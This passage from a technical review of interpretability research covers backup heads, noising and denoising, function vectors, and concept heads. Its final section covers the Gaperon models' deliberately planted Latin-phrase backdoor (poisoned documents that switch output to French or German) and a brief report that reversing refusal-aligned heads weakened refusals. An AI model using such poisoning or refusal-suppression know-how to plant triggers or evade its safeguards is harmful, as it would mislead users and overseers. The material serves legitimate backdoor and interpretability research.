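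It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. Rushing and Nanda propose that an earlier component writes a signal that a task needs doing. The first capable head would then do the task and write a signal that it is done. If that head were missing, a later one would do the task. Two findings support this idea. Backup name movers begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and some heads in GPT-2 Medium contribute less when an experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input. However, Rushing and Nanda's impression is that no such repair happens for previous-token and induction heads.

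An experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which backup heads respond to a "done" signal that comes directly from the retrieval heads. Removing the retrieval heads completely made the selected backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads did not, although the simplest version predicts that it would. The idea could still be right if other components pass the signal on.

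### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose others all the time, and that removing one side reveals the effect of the other. On this account, a "backup" component is already active before the ablation and doesn't switch on when another component fails.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four open models on statements that the model had to label true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons on a scale where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint. At each setting, they measured the total effect of later components.

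A backup that switches on should show a flat line followed by a jump. A component that responds in proportion to the signal should show a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the setting, $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, so their contributions rose as the core's signal fell. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

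These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but weaker evidence that every backup was already pushing against the answer. If $\text{own}_r = -\gamma_r$, the line passes through zero at the normal setting, so a component can contribute nothing in the intact model and still follow the law. The units were also selected because their weights promote or suppress truth-related words, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the 52-to-16 ratio depends on this selection.

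Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than the 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. The two figures measure different things, because Ahmad and colleagues used the difference between two sets of logits. They also swapped signals between matched prompts, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way removing a signal does.

The scale also shows why zero ablation can exaggerate compensation. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. These values are +1 and −1 on the scale, so setting the neuron to 0 puts it at −9. Later components then respond to a change much larger than the difference between the two prompts.

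### What noising and denoising measure

Self-repair separates a head's direct effect from its total effect within a single run. A further disagreement appears when an experimenter compares the two directions of patching. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising measure different quantities, even when both are exact. With $Y(t, o)$ as before (1 with the trigger, 0 without it), denoising gives the pure indirect effect:

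$$PIE = Y(0, o_1) - Y(0, o_0)$$

Noising gives the head's total effect, which equals the pure indirect effect plus an interaction effect:

$$TE = PIE + INT$$

$$INT = Y(1, o_1) - Y(1, o_0) - Y(0, o_1) + Y(0, o_0)$$

"Indirect" has its meaning from mediation analysis here, so the pure indirect effect includes what the head writes directly to the logits. The interaction effect is the effect of the head's output when the rest of the model has processed the trigger, minus its effect when the rest has not. It is positive if the rest of the model amplifies the head's effect and negative if it makes the head less necessary. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the bypass effect and the interaction effect.

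Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: the distance between the head's outputs on the two prompts, the distance between everything that bypasses the head on the two prompts, and the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between these states. If the later layers were linear in that region, their curvature would be zero and the two directions of patching would agree exactly. The limit is also lower when the prompts are closely matched.

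The experiments fit this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by direct effect and by total effect, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, and 0.603 for gender bias. For indirect objects, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced them with three new ones. With the three new names, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15.

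A rank correlation gives equal weight to every head, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order is mostly due to chance. A correlation of 0.15 may therefore overstate how much the two measures disagree about important heads. But the measures also disagree about heads central to the indirect-object circuit. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small, with three new names in each corrupted prompt.

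| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Total effect (noising) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

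Head 9.6 is a name mover, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) raises the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one. Ranking heads by noising alone would place it 142nd out of 144.

Artificial benchmarks mostly lack this problem. Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained language model.

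### The worked example with a backup head

In the earlier invented example, head D detects the trigger and adds 0.1, head W reads D's output and adds 2.0, and an MLP responds to W by subtracting 0.5. The score is −1 without the trigger and 0.6 with it. We now add a head B after W, which contributes 1.2 only when D is active and W is inactive. Both ordinary runs keep their scores, because W is active in the clean run and D is inactive in the corrupted one.

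Noising W removes its 2.0 and the MLP's −0.5, but B now contributes 1.2. The score falls from 0.6 to $-1 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 0.3$, so W's total effect is 0.3, compared with 1.5 without B. Denoising W still gives a pure indirect effect of 1.5, because D is inactive in the corrupted run and so B stays inactive too. The interaction effect is $0.3 - 1.5 = -1.2$, equal in magnitude to B's contribution when W is missing.

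| Component | Direct effect | Total effect (noising) | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head D | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Head W | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W and B together | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

W's self-repair is $2.0 - 0.3 = 1.7$, of which 0.5 comes from the MLP, which stops subtracting, and 1.2 comes from B. Only B's contribution appears as an interaction. The MLP subtracts the same amount in response to W in both runs, so it makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect without making noising and denoising disagree. Noising and denoising can therefore agree even when there is self-repair.

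B scores zero in every column. It is inactive in both the clean and corrupted runs, so copying its output from one to the other changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone, so no score based on these can distinguish them. In the example, the experimenter can detect B only by removing it together with W. Removing both causes a drop of 1.5, whereas removing W alone causes a drop of 0.3 and removing B alone causes none.

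### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda use two arrangements to explain why noising and denoising give different results. In an AND arrangement, a later component responds only if two heads are both active, while in an OR arrangement, either head is enough. Suppose both heads are active only when the trigger is present, and the later component adds 2.0 to the score when it responds.

| Experiment | AND | OR |
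|---|---|---|
| Noising one head | Costs 2.0 | Costs 0 |
| Denoising one head | Restores 0 | Restores 2.0 |
| Interaction effect of each head | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Noising both heads | Costs 2.0 | Costs 2.0 |

Noising finds both heads in the AND arrangement and neither in the OR arrangement, while denoising does the reverse. Unlike a head in a simple OR arrangement, head B does nothing in the clean run, so denoising misses it too.

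Real heads don't fit cleanly into the two types. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested which heads in the indirect-object circuit interact by removing them in pairs and measuring how one head's total effect changed once the other was gone. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, removing the earlier head reduced the S-inhibition head's total effect. This fits an AND arrangement, since the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the earlier heads.

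The backup heads varied more. Removing the name movers increased the total effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before, although all three have negative interaction effects. A head's interaction effect shows that its usefulness depends on the rest of the model, but not which other heads are responsible.

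### Triggers with two conditions or two routes

Many concept triggers probably involve more than one condition. A model might refuse a request only if it has a harmful purpose and asks for practical instructions. If one head detects the harm, another detects the request for instructions and a later MLP needs both, the heads form an AND arrangement. Denoising either head alone restores nothing, so someone who searches by denoising one head at a time could conclude that no head carries the trigger. If the full response measures 2.0, noising either head removes all of it, so each head scores 2.0 and the scores add up to 4.0.

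Noising heads one at a time can miss heads that matter when they are redundant. Suppose two heads both detect a request's harmful purpose, and either is enough to produce a refusal. Noising either head alone has no effect, so an experimenter could conclude that neither matters, although removing both would eliminate the refusal.

The choice of corrupted prompt can also hide the second condition. Suppose the corrupted prompt removes the harmful purpose but still asks for instructions. The head that detects instructions then writes the same vector in both runs, so patching it has no effect in either direction. The head that detects harm appears to produce the whole response alone, because the instruction head is already active in the corrupted run. Revealing both heads requires prompts that remove each condition separately and one that removes both.

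This conflicts somewhat with the usual advice to keep the two prompts as similar as possible. In the indirect-object task, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second in GPT-2 Small when the corrupted prompt has three new names and no repetition. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. The closer match reduces the interaction effects because the comparison no longer tests for the repetition.

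### Ranking by the pure effect alone

One possible remedy is to discard the interaction term and rank heads by their pure indirect effects, which helps with the name movers. Head 9.9 ranks first by this measure and 12th by noising. The four backups that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th, compared with between 15th and 128th by noising.

But the pure indirect effect misses other heads. The circuit contains nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all nine rank in the top 26 by noising. Only one of them, head 5.5, ranks in the top 26 by pure indirect effect, in 19th place with an effect of 0.02. These heads pass on the information that a name has been repeated, and later heads must combine it with the names in the sentence. Copying one head's output into a prompt with three different names supplies only part of the information the later heads use.

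This is a serious failure for research on triggers. The repeated name is the trigger in this task, and ranking by the pure effect misses nearly all the heads that detect it, though it keeps those that write the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the interaction effect and report it as a finding. Measuring it requires only the clean score, the corrupted score and one patched run in each direction. Average effects can still be poor predictors of the effect on a single prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

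Knowing each head's direct and total effects still isn't enough to predict what happens when an experimenter removes several heads at once. In the same experiments, corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because those heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

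### Measuring heads again after a removal

Testing every combination of heads would reveal all such effects, but the number of combinations is far too large. Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search that starts from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure how much removing each other head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the known set removed. The score is the increase:

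$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after the known set}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output. An irrelevant head scores zero, and so does a head that is equally important in both conditions. A backup like B scores highly. The search needs two additional runs per head for each prompt, however many heads are in the known set, and the growth reflects all of the head's interactions with that set.

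With the three name movers as the known set, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score that uses only the intact model. To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. With those sets, a backup ranked above a non-backup only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

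The method may also have found heads missing from the original list. With the name movers removed, holding the method's eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while doing the same to the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57. It is plausible that the list was incomplete, since Wang and colleagues chose their eight with an arbitrary cut-off.

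The results were weaker for other types of head. Across 12 tests that included S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried averaged 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of them. The method's results also depend on which heads are removed first. In the worked example, removing W would reveal B, but removing D would not, because B responds only when D has detected the trigger.

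## Heads that carry a task or a word's meaning

A prompt can trigger a behaviour without naming it. After "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model will usually continue "tall:" with "short", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Picking up a task from a few examples like this is called in-context learning. The task itself triggers the behaviour, and some heads must carry information about it from the examples to the position where the model answers.

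### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for these heads using more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capital cities or French translations. Much of their work was on GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads. For each task, they ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers within the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". This kept the words and the format but removed the relation between each word and its answer.

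To score head $h$, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the head's output with its task average $\bar o_h$, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}_h = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ o_h := \bar o_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The mean of this number over all tasks and prompts is the head's average indirect effect. The procedure is denoising, except that it patches in an average instead of the value from one clean run. As in mediation analysis, "indirect" includes what the head writes straight to the logits. Averaging weakens anything specific to one prompt, so a head that copies a particular word should score lower than one that writes much the same thing on every prompt for the task.

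The ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues added up the ten average outputs for a task $t$ to get its function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h\, \in\, \text{top heads}} \bar o_h$$

They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last position of a different prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. When the prompt contained only the query word, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, where they used 100 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. On prompts with shuffled examples, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The choice of heads mattered, since adding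 the average of the whole residual stream instead brought GPT-J to only 9.5% without examples.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 2.4% of the time normally and 52.7% of the time with the antonym vector, even though the correct completion is a synonym. The English-to-French translation vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well.

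The method extends to newer models that also take images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used it to find heads in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL that carry relations such as "above" or "holding". Adding the function vectors improved accuracy on questions without examples, but both models started out poor at the task. Even with four examples, Qwen3-VL named the right object in only 26.8% of the synthetic images.

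### Do the promoted words explain the effect?

A function vector for capitals might just raise the scores of city names, leaving the rest of the model to favour the right one. Todd and colleagues checked which words each vector promotes by passing it directly through the model's final normalisation and unembedding. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the vector for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks", but the vector for French translation gave mostly meaningless fragments.

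They then built new vectors that promote the same words in the same proportions. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and another matched all of GPT-J's roughly 50,000. The table shows accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Same top 100 tokens | Same scores for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
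| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, capitalisation and French, a vector with the same top words is about a tenth as effective as the original. Its direct effect on those words would be much the same, so most of the original vector's total effect must come from what later layers do with that vector. The capital-cities task is a partial exception, although its results varied widely between runs. The last column is less informative because a vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 entries. Matching 50,000 scores therefore largely fixes the vector's direction, and some of the original effect should return whatever the mechanism.

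The vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. Anything added to the residual stream stays there until the end, so the vectors' direct contribution to the logits should be nearly the same at whichever layer they were added, apart from changes in scale. The loss in late layers therefore also suggests that the vectors depend on later heads and MLPs to carry out the task, much as head D in the invented example depended on head W.

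### How the examples combine

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so each example might contribute its own part of the function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention so that the last position could attend only to the query and one example, and recorded the resulting vector. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weights depended on an example's place in the prompt but were the same for every prompt in a batch. Adding the weighted sum to a prompt without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect.

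With ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads generally attend more to later examples. When the researchers wrote prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. If the task is to put words in lower case, for instance, "Cat: cat" shows the task, but "dog: dog" could also mean "copy the word". The difference in attention disappeared when the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous ones, so the keys must contain some information about how useful an example is.

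The preference was stronger when examples could attend to earlier examples. To find out why, the researchers ran the model with and without this attention between examples, then combined the queries and keys from one run with the values from the other. Changes in the queries and keys gave the most consistent improvements, while changes in the values helped only on some tasks. In ambiguous prompts, then, the model identifies the task largely through the QK circuit, which determines which examples it attends to.

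### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, which is the share of its attention on the next token to copy in a repeated random sequence, and a function-vector score based on the average indirect effect. They took the top 2% of heads by each score.

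In seven models, the function-vector heads and induction heads had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads when they spared those that were also in the top 2% for function vectors. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

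Self-repair could hide the importance of induction heads if either group were enough to do the task. But then removing only the function-vector heads should also have had little effect, and it did not. The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the function-vector score measures how much a head helps with tasks of this kind, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random text. Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested the heads on different tasks, which prevents direct leakage but doesn't remove the function-vector heads' advantage.

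Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from differences in how the studies measured behaviour. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. A model can therefore use one group of heads to predict ordinary prose from earlier text and rely mainly on another to follow a set of examples.

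The two types also appear at different times in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that went the other way. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their attention may become more varied during training. Preventing induction heads from forming would test the first idea more directly.

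### Concept induction heads

Induction heads copy one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens, and a word's translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word or its meaning. Like the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5, such heads would extend induction beyond exact repeats.

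Their test uses a sequence of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then repeat, followed by "w". The corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first half, so it contains nothing to copy. The researchers patch one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at the last random token, just before the second "w", and measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" as the token after that "w". A head that raises it may be carrying the whole word, since a head that copies only the next token would promote "w" instead. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the effect on the very next token.

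The concept score measures only a head's indirect effect, because the head writes at one position and the model predicts "ax" at the next, so a later head has to carry the change across. This may partly explain why the scores are tiny. In Llama 2 7B, the top head raised the probability by only 0.0011, though that was still about ten times as much as the second head did. The need for a later head may also affect which layers the concept heads appear in. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in the early-middle layers and token heads more often in late ones. But a head in the last layers has few or no later heads to pass its output on, so it could hardly get a high concept score.

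Attention patterns provide separate evidence that token heads and concept heads differ. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where earlier work had found that models tend to gather information about a word. The two groups had few heads in common, although some heads attended to both tokens.

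Feucht and colleagues then removed each group by mean ablation. The prompts gave a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the model had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

- Without the top concept heads, accuracy fell on translations, synonyms and antonyms, while the model could still copy nonsense tokens.
- Without the top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but translation and the other tasks that depend on meaning were unaffected.
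- English words survived either removal, presumably because the model can copy them by either route.

Results were similar in two other models, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

Removing 32 token heads led two models to paraphrase text they were asked to copy. Llama 2 7B kept a sentence's meaning but changed the word order and some of the words. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 because removing more heads could stop the copying altogether. The examples fit the idea that concept heads supply a meaning, which the model then puts into words again.

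To test what concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 on a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. If the first prompt asked for the Italian word for "child", the patched model often produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the meaning but not the output language. When they instead patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.

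In translation, different heads can carry the word's meaning and the task of putting it into a particular language. But in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had by far the highest function-vector score, so at least one head probably contributes to both.

### Choosing heads by what they write

Scoring heads by patching is slow. In a model with 1,024 heads, computing Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector score on 37 tasks with 100 prompts each takes nearly 3.8 million runs. A faster approach is to compare each head's output with a vector for the concept.

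Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, call their version Scalable Attention Module Discovery, or SAMD. They take a concept vector $v$ from a sparse autoencoder feature, or from the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept. Each head's score is its average cosine similarity with this vector over prompts that express the concept:

$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \cos\big(o_h(p),\, v\big)$$

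The heads with the highest scores, usually five or ten in a language model, form the concept's "module". The score resembles a direct effect along an internal direction, but it doesn't depend on the length of the head's output. A head that writes a vector of length 1 exactly along $v$ scores 1. A head that writes a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.3 to $v$ scores only 0.3, even though it adds six times as much in that direction. Like direct logit attribution, the score has no baseline.

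Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Head Pursuit*, compare a head's outputs with words instead. They use matching pursuit, an older method for rebuilding a signal from a few parts of a fixed dictionary. The dictionary here is the unembedding matrix, which has one direction for each token:

1. Collect the head's outputs on many prompts.
2. Find the token direction that best matches them overall.
3. Fit the outputs as closely as possible with the directions chosen so far, and subtract the fit.
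4. Repeat with what is left.

In Mistral-7B, this produced "British", "European" and "German" for one head and the names of months for another. To find heads for a chosen concept, the researchers restrict the dictionary to a list of relevant words and rank heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words explain. A single step on a single prompt is equivalent to the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector by passing it through the unembedding.

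Even this is not quite a measure of direct effect, because for Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the tokens in the question, not just the last one.

Both methods, like a ranking by direct effect, could find W in the invented example but would probably overlook D. For example, the function vector for French translation makes GPT-J translate, but it directly promotes mostly meaningless fragments, so a search for heads that write French words might miss the heads that produce it. Choosing heads by causal effect avoids this problem, but the result depends on the corrupted prompts, and testing heads one at a time can miss those that are redundant or work only in combination. Causal effect also doesn't show what a head writes, while the word lists from matching pursuit at least suggest it.

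### Scaling the chosen heads

Both teams tested their selections by multiplying the chosen heads' outputs by a number $s$. Setting $s$ to 0 removes the heads' contributions, values above 1 strengthen them, and −1 reverses them. Su and colleagues reversed the outputs of the five heads most aligned with a "French" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. The share of French replies to 3,188 French questions fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the feature vector lowered the share to 3.98% at best.

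Other modules were less precise. Reversing the "San Francisco" heads made the model include New York and London in a list of Californian cities, so the intervention disrupted more than one place name. Multiplying a module's output by 10,000 made the model keep repeating the concept. Outputs that large far outweigh everything else in the residual stream, so the repetition mainly shows which words the heads promote directly. Su and colleagues also found heads aligned with refusal, and reversing them made three chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

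Their results for reasoning are weak. Strengthening five "reasoning" heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma 7B. The Llama gain is about 11 of 1,319 questions, which could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers tried several values of $s$. They also chose the heads using 100 of the test questions, without the answers.

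Basile and colleagues included better controls. They selected heads in Mistral-7B for country names, reversed them, and tested the model on general knowledge questions. With eight or more heads reversed, accuracy fell noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and more slowly on the rest. Reversing heads chosen by the logit lens lowered accuracy equally on both kinds of question, and reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect. In a similar test on toxic language, reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic replies by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Reversing heads chosen by the logit lens reduced it by 29% and 32%.

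The method also worked on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images. Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all the colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

As Basile and colleagues note, reversing a head also changes the input to later layers. The test therefore measures total effects, although both teams selected heads by something closer to a direct effect. Reversal is also a larger change than removal, because it subtracts the head's direct contribution twice instead of once. Success with $s = -1$ shows that the chosen heads can control a concept, but it may overstate how much the model relies on them in ordinary use.

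## Triggers that switch the output language

The Gaperon models write French after either a French context (a concept trigger) or a planted Latin phrase (a string trigger). Researchers can use them to compare the two kinds of trigger for the same behaviour in the same model.

### A planted Latin phrase

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest one 1B. Besides the three-word Latin phrase for French, Godey and colleagues planted a similar phrase that switches English output to German. They chose a harmless behaviour so that others could study a realistic backdoor without anyone releasing a dangerous model.

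The poisoned documents start in English and continue in the other language after the phrase. In one, the Latin phrase interrupts an English sentence about software for storing "large volumes", which then continues in French with "de données" ("of data"). Each trigger had 25,600 such documents, and the models saw each one only once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger was almost as reliable, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%.

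### Heads for the phrase and heads for the language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched for the heads behind both kinds of switch and measured how much the two sets overlap. They split each of 1,000 English passages into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers then ran two experiments:

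- **The phrase.** The clean prompt is an English context followed by the real trigger. The corrupted prompt has one of ten fake triggers instead, which are Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word.
- **The language.** The clean prompt is a context in the target language, such as French. The corrupted prompt is the same context in English, and neither prompt contains a Latin phrase.

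The corrupted prompt contains a fake trigger because any Latin phrase in an English text might make French a little more likely. That general effect is then present in both runs and cancels out.

In both experiments, Lasnier and colleagues patched one head at a time into the corrupted run. Like Todd and colleagues in their search for function vectors, they used the head's average output $\bar o_h$ over all the clean prompts. The score is the change in the log probability of $y$, the first token of the continuation in the target language:

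$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,\ o_h := \bar o_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the corrupted prompt.

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of ten with $n$ heads in common, this is

$$J = \frac{n}{20 - n}$$

In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six shared heads). Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

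Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is somewhat too low, because the highest-scoring heads for the phrase lie mostly in the upper third of the model. But two random sets of ten from the upper third would still share only about 0.3 heads, so the observed overlap is far larger than similar depth alone would explain.

Heads 27.17 (head 17 of layer 27), 30.0 and 30.2 stood out in both French experiments on the 8B model. The heads that mattered most for a French context also mattered for Italian and Spanish contexts, although neither language has a planted trigger. These heads therefore seem to carry the output language in general and are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning. The French and German phrases also shared three of ten heads in the smallest model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model.

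Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the planted triggers take over the model's existing language heads. The overlap supports this for the final step, in which the model produces French words, but it provides much less evidence about how the model detects either trigger. Both experiments measure the probability of a French token, so a late head that promotes French words would score highly in both, regardless of how the model came to choose French.

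The researchers also compared the average output of each model's most strongly shared head after the trigger phrase with its average output after a context in the matching language. For French in the 8B model, where this is head 27.17, the two outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.37. The other models and German gave values up to 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Outputs for different languages had similarities closer to zero, so a shared head's output differs between French and German. With a similarity of only 0.37, though, the 8B head's outputs after the French phrase and after real French could still differ considerably.

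### Removing the shared heads

If the model needs the shared heads, removing them should make it worse at producing the new language. Lasnier and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the shared heads, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measured perplexity on the translated continuation. Perplexity rises as the model predicts a text less well. From each result, they subtracted the perplexity after removing the same number of random heads.

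For German, the difference ranged from about 0.2 to 50 depending on the model, both with the German phrase and with a German context. For French, it was close to zero in the 8B and 24B models, and only the smallest model showed a noticeable effect.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the larger models have backup pathways for producing French, because French made up so much of their training data. This form of self-repair is plausible, but they did not look for the pathways. Perplexity may also hide an effect, because it is averaged over the whole continuation and the first few French words make more French likely. Removing the heads could make the first French word much less likely and still barely change the average. A model that is weak in German would have more trouble continuing in it, with or without the first few German words. Measuring how often the model still switches languages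 after the heads are removed would be a more direct test.

In the larger models, the patching results show that the shared heads can push the output towards French, but not that the switch to French depends on them.

### From the phrase to the last position

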